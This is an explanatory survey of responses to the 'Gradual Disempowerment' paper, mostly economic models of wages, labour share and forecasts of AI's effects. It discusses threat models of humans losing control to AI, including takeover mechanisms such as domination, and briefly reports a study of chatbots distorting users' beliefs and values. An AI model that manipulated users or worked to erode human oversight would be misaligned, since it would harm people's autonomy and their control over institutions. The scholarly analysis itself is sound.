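# How economists, AI ethics scholars and proponents of AI as normal technology have received the gradual disempowerment argument

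## The gradual disempowerment argument and its critics outside AI safety

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that results from artificial intelligence (AI) replacing people in many small steps. It differs from the older and better-known idea of an AI takeover, in which AI systems, usually ones that seek power, seize control relatively suddenly. Gradual disempowerment requires only that firms, ministries and individuals keep choosing AI where it is cheaper or better, until people no longer have much say in how their institutions run.

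Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper they posted on the preprint server arXiv on 28 January 2025. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the same case at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in *Position*, under the blunter title "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment". It is a position paper, which argues for a view, and it reports no experiment, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether its premises hold.

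The gradual disempowerment argument comes from AI safety, the research community concerned mainly with severe or existential harm from advanced AI. Economists, scholars of AI ethics and people who regard AI as a "normal technology" start from other assumptions and object to different parts of the argument.

### Six claims in a chain

The reasoning of *Gradual Disempowerment* runs roughly like this:

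1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present.
2. Two things keep them that way. People act on them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. And institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives them a reason to serve people even when nobody is pressing them to. This second influence is *implicit alignment*.
3. AI removes the dependence, because it offers a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, from factory work and management to art and companionship.
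4. Institutions already pursue some aims that harm people, and AI lets them pursue those aims harder.
5. Failures spread. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend.
6. The loss of influence becomes effectively irreversible, which the authors count as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. Without the claim about existing bad aims, it still implies that institutions will drift away from people, only more slowly. If failures did not spread, a government could in principle still rescue its citizens from a collapsing labour market. But very little of the argument survives if institutions never depended on people in the way claimed, or if AI leaves that dependence in place.

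Implicit alignment, unlike voting, works without anyone deliberately trying to influence the system. A ruler who wants only money and soldiers still has reason to keep the population fed and fairly content, because the population supplies both. The lay summary of *Position* says that societal systems have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". The word "only" implies that elections, courts and consumer choice would not hold for long on their own, and *Position* predicts that AI will weaken those too. It describes politicians who still nominally decide but who turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to draft them.

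The paper applies this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, AI takes over the work and then the decisions about what to produce. The less familiar cultural argument is that customs that killed their followers or left them unable to work have tended to die out, which kept cultures within a range that people could live with. That limit disappears once nobody needs human work. Even the otherwise sceptical *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a discussion forum for AI safety researchers, calls this a great point. For the state, Jedlička (2026) sums up the feared result in *Why do we need social singularity?* as a techno-bureaucracy under AI that is effective at its tasks but lacks working channels for democratic participation.

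### A state that stops living on wages

Taxes are the clearest example of how the links connect. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

Suppose a government raises 60 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages (the numbers are invented). Its ministers have reason to look after citizens even if they don't care about them, because schools and clinics raise taxable wages, and because the government would lose 30 units if half the workforce went on strike, emigrated or hid its income. Then AI becomes cheaper than workers in one occupation after another. Wage taxes fall to 10 units, and the government makes up the difference by taxing the profits of firms that run on AI. If half the remaining workforce did the same now, the government would lose only 5 units.

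The government still wants revenue, growth and security. But a new school no longer pays for itself, while AI gives the police and the government's publicists much better tools. The firms that pay the new taxes now have the leverage workers used to have, and they can spend some of their profits on lobbying and media, which makes it harder to pass a law against replacing workers. By the time most voters want the old arrangement back, the government would have to give up most of its income to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues see a precedent in rentier states, countries whose governments rely on income from oil or other resources and so need little from their citizens.

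In the tax example, citizens lose bargaining power but keep their votes. An electorate that can withhold only 5 units of revenue can still, on paper, dismiss the government, and a sceptic may reasonably ask why that should stop working. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore has to rely on the claim that votes count because people could harm rulers who ignored them. The tax example illustrates this substantial claim about politics but does not prove it.

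### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps wealthier than today, but their share of influence shrinks. The citizens of the invented country might live very well on public payments but have almost no say in what the country does. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs.

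In every domain, people could lose influence and still be well provided for, or they could lose both. A state might look after its citizens generously without consulting them, or it might stop looking after them. Jedlička notes that "Gradual Disempowerment" compares the worse political outcome to the situation of cattle on an industrial farm. Losing influence could lead to that outcome through competition for resources. According to the lay summary, human flourishing takes a good deal of land, energy and materials, and people without influence may be unable to defend their claim to them. This competition connects the paper's concerns about tax bases and cultural drift to possible human extinction.

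*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment with three mechanisms that Bales (2024) identified in writing about disempowerment through AI takeover. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want; in disenfranchisement, they play the key part in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment most resembles disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment most resembles incapacitation. Gradual disempowerment need not involve domination, because it can happen in full without any AI system trying to rule.

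"Disempowerment" also has a third use, which causes some confusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, concerns *situational* disempowerment, in which a user comes away from a chatbot with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not authentically their own. The study treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent, structural form of disempowerment. It also suggests that the situational form could lead to the structural one. If teams of people and AI systems distort their human members' values and still outcompete people working alone, economically important work could drift away from human values. But a person can rely too much on a chatbot even in a society whose institutions work well, so evidence of situational disempowerment is not yet evidence of the structural form.

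### What outsiders dispute

The quarrel with critics outside AI safety comes down to four premises.

One part of the argument is that human labour loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that competes with people at nearly everything. This is close to what many writers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI able to do all or nearly all economically valuable work. A critic can doubt that such systems will arrive soon, or accept the assumption and still question whether human work would become worthless.

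The argument also assumes that people lose influence when demand for their labour falls. Critics object that people also have influence through property and votes. Some people within AI safety raise this objection too. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* grants that wages may vanish but expects income to flow to human owners of capital. It therefore predicts a dangerous concentration of power among a few people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a loss of power for everyone.

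The paper's argument also depends on institutions adopting AI quickly and then failing to correct course, and either assumption could be wrong. If adoption takes many decades, societies will have more time to react, and even fast adoption need not end in permanent loss if they react well.

The last premise is that today's institutions are an acceptable baseline. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes them as "fairly well aligned with human interests", which raises the question of which humans. The paper touches on this question in a footnote about justice. People whom the present order already excludes may find it odd to hear that losing it is the danger.

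### Three groups of critics

Economists tend to look for a mechanism that shows how replacing workers with AI would affect wages, the return on capital and the prices of consumer goods. The evidence they accept includes formal models with explicit assumptions and data on employment, pay and the labour share (the fraction of national income paid for human work). They usually compare AI with earlier waves of automation, and they give little weight to arguments about incentives that lack quantities. They disagree about whether machines could displace labour on a large scale. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work the paper cites, have taken the possibility seriously, while others consider the wholesale replacement of workers too remote or too poorly specified to plan around. An economist who forecasts modest effects from AI may still be pessimistic about who will gain from it.

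**AI ethics** is the research community concerned mainly with justice, accountability and power in AI systems as organisations build and use them. It typically relies on evidence of documented harm, such as audits of deployed systems, court records and testimony from the people affected. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the American health software company Epic did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Researchers who rely on such evidence need to be persuaded that a risk without present victims deserves attention alongside risks that have them. This group is also divided. Some scholars see talk of existential risk as a distraction from present harms. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work spans ethics and safety, instead argues that such harms can build up until some trigger causes an irreversible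 collapse, which she calls accumulative risk. AI ethics scholars already study most of the harms she lists, which include manipulation, surveillance, economic destabilisation and the infringement of rights. Direct replies to Kulveit and colleagues are scarce in all three groups, and scarcest in AI ethics.

**Proponents of AI as normal technology** take their name from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades. Normal technologies in their sense include major ones such as electricity and the internet. Their argument depends on distinguishing the invention of a method from its diffusion, or spread into actual use. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*,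 illustrate the stages with one example: language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product built on them, and individuals making simple apps are the early adopters.

This group bases its view on the record of earlier technologies and on measurements of AI use. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric dynamos took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their factories. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That survey is now two years old, so it supports counting hours instead of users better than it supports any claim about present levels of use.

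Proponents of AI as normal technology also worry about its effects on society. Their founding essay lists mass surveillance, concentration of power, democratic backsliding and worsening inequality among the systemic risks of AI, and attributes them to people and organisations that use AI for their own ends. Much of that could appear in an AI ethics paper, and Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves catalogued harmful uses of prediction in criminal justice and child welfare. Readers who like the "normal technology" label disagree about what follows from it. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell, who admires the phrase, insists that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or labour displacement. The reviewer also expects people to misread the word "normal", and thinks the misreading will be useful.

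### Replies to the paper and arguments that bear on it

Jedlička's August 2026 critique disputes the paper by name. He works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences and argues mainly from sociology and the history of technology, so he doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. He objects that all the feedback loops in the paper make matters worse, and that people hardly figure as actors who organise and fight back. This fairly describes the paper's emphasis. The authors do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer "Not necessarily" and turn to the obstacles.

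Most of what the three groups have written instead attacks a premise that the paper needs, for reasons unrelated to the paper. In the passage of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that comes closest to gradual disempowerment, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and judge such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. If they are right, the final step to permanent catastrophe is doubtful. But slow diffusion does not answer the point about dependence, because a state can lose its need for its citizens' wages over fifty years as well as over ten, and the citizens would end up with the same 5 units to withhold.

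Work that predates January 2025, such as Bales's, is even less direct evidence of how the gradual disempowerment paper was received. It can supply a better concept or a counterexample, but it cannot be treated as a judgment of the paper, which did not yet exist.

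## Whether human labour would lose its value

The only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* shows wages rising for years while AI takes over one task after another, then falling steeply shortly before it takes over the last one. Kulveit and colleagues drew it as a simplified version of one of four scenarios that the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*.

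A drop in the value of human labour matters because it would undercut implicit alignment. Economists disagree about whether it would happen, though hardly any of them are responding to Kulveit and colleagues. Korinek and Suh wrote ten months before Kulveit and colleagues' paper appeared, and the debate about comparative advantage had also begun before it came out. Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who has since published one of the most developed models, does not cite the paper.

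### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need to do each one. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks near the bottom, and walking on two legs over rough ground ranks much higher, even though it feels easy to people. As computing improves, machines become able to do more of the tasks that people can do, starting from the bottom of the ranking, and only people can do the rest. All the tasks contribute to final output, and an abundance of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

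An economy might have ten units of capital (machines of every kind) for each unit of labour. If machines can do half the tasks, the capital is spread over that half at a density of 20, and the labour over the other half at a density of 2. Labour is scarcer, so it earns a premium. If machines can do 80% of tasks, the densities are 12.5 and 5. At about 91%, both are 11 and the premium is gone, so an employer pays the same whether a person or a machine does the next job.

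In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, total wages start to fall before full automation. They rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by roughly 85%.

The run holds the stock of machines fixed. If people save and build more machines, labour becomes scarce again, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation, which they simulated four times.

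| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, with a long tail of tasks left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

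Kulveit and colleagues based their chart on the baseline AGI scenario. That scenario's 20-year timeline and the aggressive scenario's 5-year timeline both come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Korinek and Suh therefore assumed the date of the collapse in their model, so the chart is not a forecast of when it would happen.

### Whether the tasks run out

In the two AGI scenarios, unlike business as usual, there is a limit to how difficult tasks can be. Korinek and Suh argue that such a limit exists because a human brain performs a finite amount of computation, so an automation frontier that keeps advancing must eventually pass everything a brain can do. Without a limit, machines take over more tasks every year, but some always remain beyond the frontier.

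Many economists would object that the list of tasks isn't fixed, because new technology has always brought new jobs. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are made up of old components. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output to aim for, types an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models existed. If the components are old, a machine that has mastered them can also do the next new job.

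Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, one of the few direct responses to the chart, addresses this point. Nottingham wanted to believe that tasks have no upper limit, since occupations keep subdividing, and many people now do narrow versions of what was once the work of a scribe or a philosopher. Nottingham also thought AI might make people more capable, so that they kept taking on harder tasks. A point from the economist Philip Trammell changed Nottingham's mind: if people still earn good wages for something, firms have a continuing incentive to automate it. Korinek and Suh's model leaves out this incentive because its automation frontier advances at a set speed whatever people earn, so wages could fall even where their curves show wages rising.

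An endless supply of tasks doesn't guarantee good wages in the original model either. If the unautomated share shrinks too fast, capital can't keep up and wages collapse. With the parameter values used in the simulations, this happens when more than 18% of the remaining tasks are automated each year. Below 9%, faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, it slows wage growth, though wages still rise. These are long-run results that assume a constant savings rate, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The rise and then fall in wage growth is more interesting, because someone could welcome faster automation today and fear it later without contradiction.

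Korinek and Suh extend the model in two ways that have opposite effects on wages. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if the tasks never run out. In a simulation where that resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. When they instead let machines automate research too, productivity grows fast enough for wages to rise again after the collapse. They expect both effects to occur in reality but leave it to others to model them together.

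With their parameters, the "collapse" would take wages from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after full automation, a loss of nearly two thirds. Workers in the same model would also earn 0.5 if machines could do nothing at all. Partial automation raises wages well above that level by making labour scarce, and full automation removes that gain.

### Comparative advantage and the rent of compute

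If AI can do every task better than any human, the usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other output to make that good than other producers would, so even someone who is worse than everyone at everything has a comparative advantage in something. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she doesn't spend operating.

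The economics writer Noah Smith applied comparative advantage to AI in a 2024 essay, which Steve Newman quotes at length in a rebuttal, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. Smith grants that AI may become better than people at every task. But he argues that something, most obviously chip production, will always limit how much AI there is, and that the AI that exists will be busy with the most valuable work, leaving the rest for people. He thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like those of 2024.

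Suppose, using invented numbers, that compute (the use of AI hardware) does in 0.1 hour what a person does in one hour. No employer will then pay the person more per hour than a tenth of the hourly rent of compute. The highest possible hourly wage is 5 dollars if compute rents for 50 dollars an hour, 50 dollars if it rents for 500 dollars, and 10 cents if it rents for 1 dollar. The person has work and comparative advantage holds in all three cases, so the dispute is about how high the rent will be.

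Smith has told readers who expect compute to become very cheap that the relevant cost is opportunity cost, the value of the other things the compute could be doing. That value rises as AI becomes more useful. He is right about which cost matters, but the value of those other uses also depends on how much compute already exists. The first million copies of an AI chemist might earn a fortune, but if the ten-billionth has only minor problems left to solve, compute will rent for only what solving those problems is worth.

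Maxwell Tabarrok, who also writes on economics, relies more on history. He says workers have received 50 to 60% of income for at least two centuries, even as machines took over almost all the work people did in 1800. In his account, automation made goods cheaper, so customers had money left to spend on other people's work, and it gave the remaining workers better equipment. He adds that low-skilled workers prospered as the number of more capable people grew, because they could trade with those people.

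Kulveit and colleagues cite nearly the same statistic, a US labour share of around 60% for over a century, as a sign of how heavily the economy depends on people. The statistic does little to settle the question for either side. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages also do well as long as labour stays scarce, which is how they describe the past 200 years, so one would expect this record whether or not a collapse lay ahead. Tabarrok regards his argument as plausible and supported by history, not as a mathematical deduction.

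### A job that doesn't feed you

Newman disputes the assumption that there is always some wage at which hiring a person makes sense. A human surgeon with a lower success rate than an AI, or a human driver who crashes more delivery vans, is not worth hiring at any wage. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than an AI would need to finish it, and the jobs that remain may change too quickly for people to retrain.

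To add the objection about overhead to the invented example, suppose that finding, briefing and checking a worker costs 20 cents for each hour worked. At a rent of 50 dollars, the ceiling on the wage falls from 5 dollars to 4.80. At a rent of 1 dollar, the ceiling was only 10 cents before overhead, so no positive wage is now worth paying. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees work only while the overhead costs less than the compute the person saves.

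A commenter under Newman's essay defends Smith by saying that AI would be working on fusion power and curing disease, so diverting it to other work would cost an enormous sum. That is the 500-dollar case, where people may earn good money. But Smith acknowledges that if AI is that valuable, its owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could no longer afford fuel or food. He expects governments to prevent this by limiting AI's energy use or taxing its owners.

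Newman points out that the argument began as a claim that economics guarantees work for people and has now become a claim that societies would not let people starve. The new claim may well be true, but it needs a political defence, because it assumes that a government would still answer to people whose work it no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that assumption.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the fear about land and energy into a standard production function. His essay for the research organisation Epoch AI came out four days before the gradual disempowerment paper, so it cannot be a response to it. By AGI he means technology that can substitute for workers in every task, physical ones included. Output is

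Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and the exponents a and b are positive and sum to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more unit of labour adds:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Because a is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes, and an AGI that can replace a worker counts as labour. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 representing land (these numbers are again invented). If AGI multiplies the labour supply by ten while capital stays the same, the wage falls by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only about 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology offsets the loss. Without land in the formula, b could be 0.4, and tenfold growth in both labour and capital would leave the wage unchanged.

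Barnett thinks long-run wages depend on whether technology improves fast enough to offset the scarcity of resources that nobody can make more of. He thinks it could do so for many years, even after AGI is in wide use, but not forever, because physical limits exist. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, wages fall towards the cost of sustaining the cheapest worker. When all workers are human, that cost sets a floor under wages, since starvation shrinks the workforce. If the cheapest worker is a machine that needs less energy than a human body, the floor is below what people need to live.

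Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These guesses do not follow from the formula, which contains no dates. He also stresses that he is writing about wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

His treatment of comparative advantage is short and convincing. The principle shows that people gain more by trading than by not trading, but not that they gain enough to buy food, and one can always "create" a job by accepting a low enough wage. Smith and Tabarrok can accept this, because their optimism rests on two predictions that don't follow from the principle: that compute will stay scarce, and that people will keep control of the wealth it creates.

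### Restrepo's model: steady wages, vanishing share

In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest that Restrepo's work can be read as a formal version of the opportunity-cost argument. The comparison is apt, though Smith would not entirely like Restrepo's conclusion.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter for a conference volume of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, defines AGI as the knowledge that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with enough compute. Automating a given job may still be wasteful even when it is feasible. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their comment on the chapter, praise this as an economic definition that people can reason about. Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic,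 assumes that AGI arrives and that compute then grows without limit.

He divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. Economic growth stalls without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods, advancing science or keeping order. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and he suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

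Restrepo's main result is that compute eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. He explains that if AI did some of this essential work and people did the rest, compute would keep growing but the number of people would not, so the work left to people would limit growth. The economy can keep growing only if compute does both kinds of work. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which implies that people and AI should specialise and trade. But in the textbook theory of trade, a country that is enormous relative to its trading partner also makes both goods, and it sets their relative price.

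From then on, a worker's wage equals the rent of the compute that her work saves. If replacing an hour of her work takes 0.1 hour of compute, her hourly wage is a tenth of the hourly rent of compute, as in the invented example. Workers choose the task they can do that would take the most compute to automate. People in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than the rent of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise someone would replace them.

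In Restrepo's model, the rent on compute, measured in goods, settles at a positive level, because additional compute can expand every kind of essential work at once and so always remains useful. Better software doesn't undermine this, provided that it improves at every task. If AI comes to need half as much compute for every task, each hour of compute produces twice as much, and its rent in goods doubles. The wage, which was a tenth of a rent of 50, becomes a twentieth of a rent of 100, so it is still 5. To this extent, the model supports Smith.

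Workers' share of national income can fall even if their wages do not. If it would take 1 unit of compute to replace all human work, and machines also supply 1 unit, workers receive 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, of national income. If machine compute grows to 99 units, workers receive 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Their wage is still 1 unit of compute and buys the same goods as before, but the economy has grown from 2 units to 100. These percentages match Restrepo's formula exactly if compute takes over all kinds of work. If people alone still do some supplementary work, the true share is lower than the formula gives.

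Restrepo expects the ratio to go far beyond 99 to 1. He cites an estimate that long-run computing capacity could reach 10^54 operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^15 to 10^18. He puts today's machine capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, still far below the 8 × 10^24 that eight billion brains would perform on the lowest estimate. Operations per second are a crude guide to what it takes to replace a worker, but his result describes a distant limit, not the next few years.

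Restrepo concludes that total pay will not fall below its level before AGI. His proof is a thought experiment in which a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce there what they produced before. In a competitive economy, they would stay outside the zone only if their work was worth at least as much there. Restrepo acknowledges that this fails if production needs another scarce resource, such as the land in Barnett's argument, because the zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for it. He thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, but Barnett thinks this expansion will eventually end.

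A second qualification is that the economy "before AGI" has no compute in the formal statement. The guarantee is therefore that workers end up no worse off than in an economy without computers, but today's workers already benefit from many computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage falls to 0.5, about a third of its starting level, yet it would satisfy the same kind of guarantee because it equals the wage with no automation. The two models therefore differ less than the terms "collapse" and "higher wages" suggest.

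Restrepo's account of the transition suggests the same conclusion. If scarce compute limits automation, total wages rise smoothly, although particular groups lose pay for a while as machines take over some of their tasks. If compute is plentiful and software limits automation, firms adopt each breakthrough immediately. Wages then change abruptly, total wages can fall, and every group of workers takes a pay cut when its last task is automated.

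Wages can therefore hold up while labour's share of income disappears. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* argues this without assumptions specific to AGI. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, adding machines doesn't lower what a person can produce, so wages stagnate but don't fall to zero. If they are good but imperfect substitutes, wages can even keep rising as the stock of machines grows, though labour receives a small part of total income.

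For Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of income may well matter more than the wage. In the previous section's tax example, a strike by half the workforce at first cost the government 30 of its 100 units of revenue. If a government in Restrepo's economy taxed all income at the same rate, it would lose half of one per cent of its revenue in such a strike once machine compute had reached 99. Restrepo draws a similar contrast in his closing paragraph, though he is discussing the meaning of work, not politics. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

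This gives Kulveit and colleagues unintended support from an economist. It also means that the comparative-advantage reply, even where it succeeds, defends a claim they don't strictly need to dispute, because their account of relative disempowerment already has the labour share tending to zero while people stay rich. Income from capital might preserve people's influence in that world, but that is a separate argument.

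### What might stay human

Most of the remaining hope for labour depends on some tasks never being automated. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2026) treat the complete obsolescence of human labour as one scenario among several, with gradual automation at the milder end. They expect AI to change the value of human expertise more than it eliminates jobs, and they think it is very difficult to know which occupations will do well.

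Human labour might keep its value if some bottlenecks resist automation. If output needs every input and machines can supply all but one, the labour of the people who supply the last one becomes very valuable. Wages recover in Korinek and Suh's bout of automation because the long tail of human tasks is still there when capital catches up. Restrepo also expects large pay premiums for people whose tasks machines can't yet do, but he calls them temporary. Trammell's point explains why they might be, since a large premium also means a large reward for whoever automates the task.

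There may also be few workers who can do the tasks that machines cannot. When Korinek and Suh's model allows workers to differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns ever more, while everyone else's wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead. Average pay in such an economy could stay high for quite a while, even as many workers' wages fell.

A more popular version of the hope, which draws on Restrepo's chapter, concerns work that isn't worth automating. Fortune (2026) reported his view as being that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo himself is more careful, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, because compute will go to things like fusion energy or asteroid defence. The jobs that survive this way do so because so many people can already do them that wages are too low to justify using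 compute. A person might keep such a job for life without ever getting a real rise.

Restrepo is sceptical that people would keep demanding services because humans provide them. He allows that some patients want the empathy of a human therapist, but asks whether they still would if the alternative were a tireless team of AI experts that knew them perfectly. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. He assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch, which he treats as something that makes a job more expensive to automate.

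That works for therapy and medicine, where people mainly want a result, but less well where the person is part of the product. Adding compute cannot turn a machine's performance into a human one, so in Restrepo's terms the cost of automating such work would be infinite, which his premises rule out. If people always spent 10% of their income on things that only other people can provide, and nearly all of that money went to the providers, the labour share could not fall much below 10%, however much compute there was. In the economy of 100 units, workers would earn about 10 instead of 1.

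Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might reserve for people even after machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. But they also give two reasons to expect such jobs to erode. If AI judges were shown to be fairer and more consistent than human judges, it would be hard to justify keeping humans in the role. Robots might also become good enough to pass for human, perhaps by deliberately making a few mistakes.

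The 10% figure also depends on people having the income to spend. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems control a growing share of resources and direct spending towards their own operations. In that economy, a taste for live music would protect musicians only as far as music lovers could afford to pay for it.

Law could reserve work for people more directly, but at present it may favour replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour is subject to minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI labour carried few equivalent costs when they wrote. They add that firms and students who expect a task to be automated have less reason to invest in the skills for it, which brings the automation sooner.

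A government that wanted to protect wages would have to slow automation, and Korinek and Suh calculate the effects. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who cares only about wage growth leaves automation alone for 14 years and then slows it. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but it grows every year and eventually reaches almost all of what the country could have produced.

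## What economists forecast and what labour data show

The typical economist does not expect human labour to lose most of its value by 2050, even if AI improves very fast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each spent about eight hours on questions about output, jobs, pay and policy.

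The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, and only two came from a list of Nobel laureates and other prominent names. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in experience and region.

Respondents first gave forecasts that took all their beliefs into account, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks without costing more or being less reliable. It surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario specifies only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use it. The average economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

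The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Measure | Recent level | 2030, overall forecast | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 61% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
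| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,600 | $84,000 | $87,000 | $93,200 | $100,000 |

The unemployment forecasts understate the effect on jobs, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. Combining the two medians for 2050 suggests that about 52 of every 100 adults would have a job after rapid progress, compared with about 60 now. Part of that fall comes from an ageing population and other trends. Karger and colleagues attribute about 4 percentage points of the fall in the participation rate to AI, or roughly 10 million people.

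The labour share was 55.5% in 2025 by the survey's measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite around 60% for the past century, but there are several ways to measure the labour share, so the two figures don't establish a decline. The economists' overall forecast is for the share to fall to 50% by 2050. In the rapid-progress scenario, they expect it to fall to 45%, and the AI professionals expect 40%.

In the invented tax example, a drop from 55.5% to 45% would reduce wage taxes from 60 units to about 49. A strike by half the workforce would then cost the government about 24 units of revenue instead of 30. Workers would lose some leverage, but the government would still depend heavily on them.

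These forecasts challenge the gradual disempowerment argument less than they may appear to. The rapid scenario describes AI that is better than people at most tasks, while Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that competes with people at nearly everything. Wages in Korinek and Suh's simulation also hold up until machines can do most tasks, so an economist could expect wages to collapse eventually and still give the median answers.

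The economists forecast modest growth even though AI would have another 20 years to improve after 2030. The reason they mentioned most often was slow and uneven diffusion, and they compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

The economists were also not very confident in their forecasts. When Karger and colleagues pooled their full ranges for 2050 under rapid AI progress, they found about a 14% probability that the labour force participation rate would be below 45%. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

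Economists who expect the same AI progress can still disagree about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. They divided the variation in long-run forecasts into disagreement about AI progress and disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and found that the second accounted for most of it. Better evidence about the pace of AI progress would therefore leave much of the dispute over labour unresolved.

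The Clark Center asked its panel of leading US economists whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade, and they were also unsure. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed on the direction of the effect on productivity but were uncertain about its size.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

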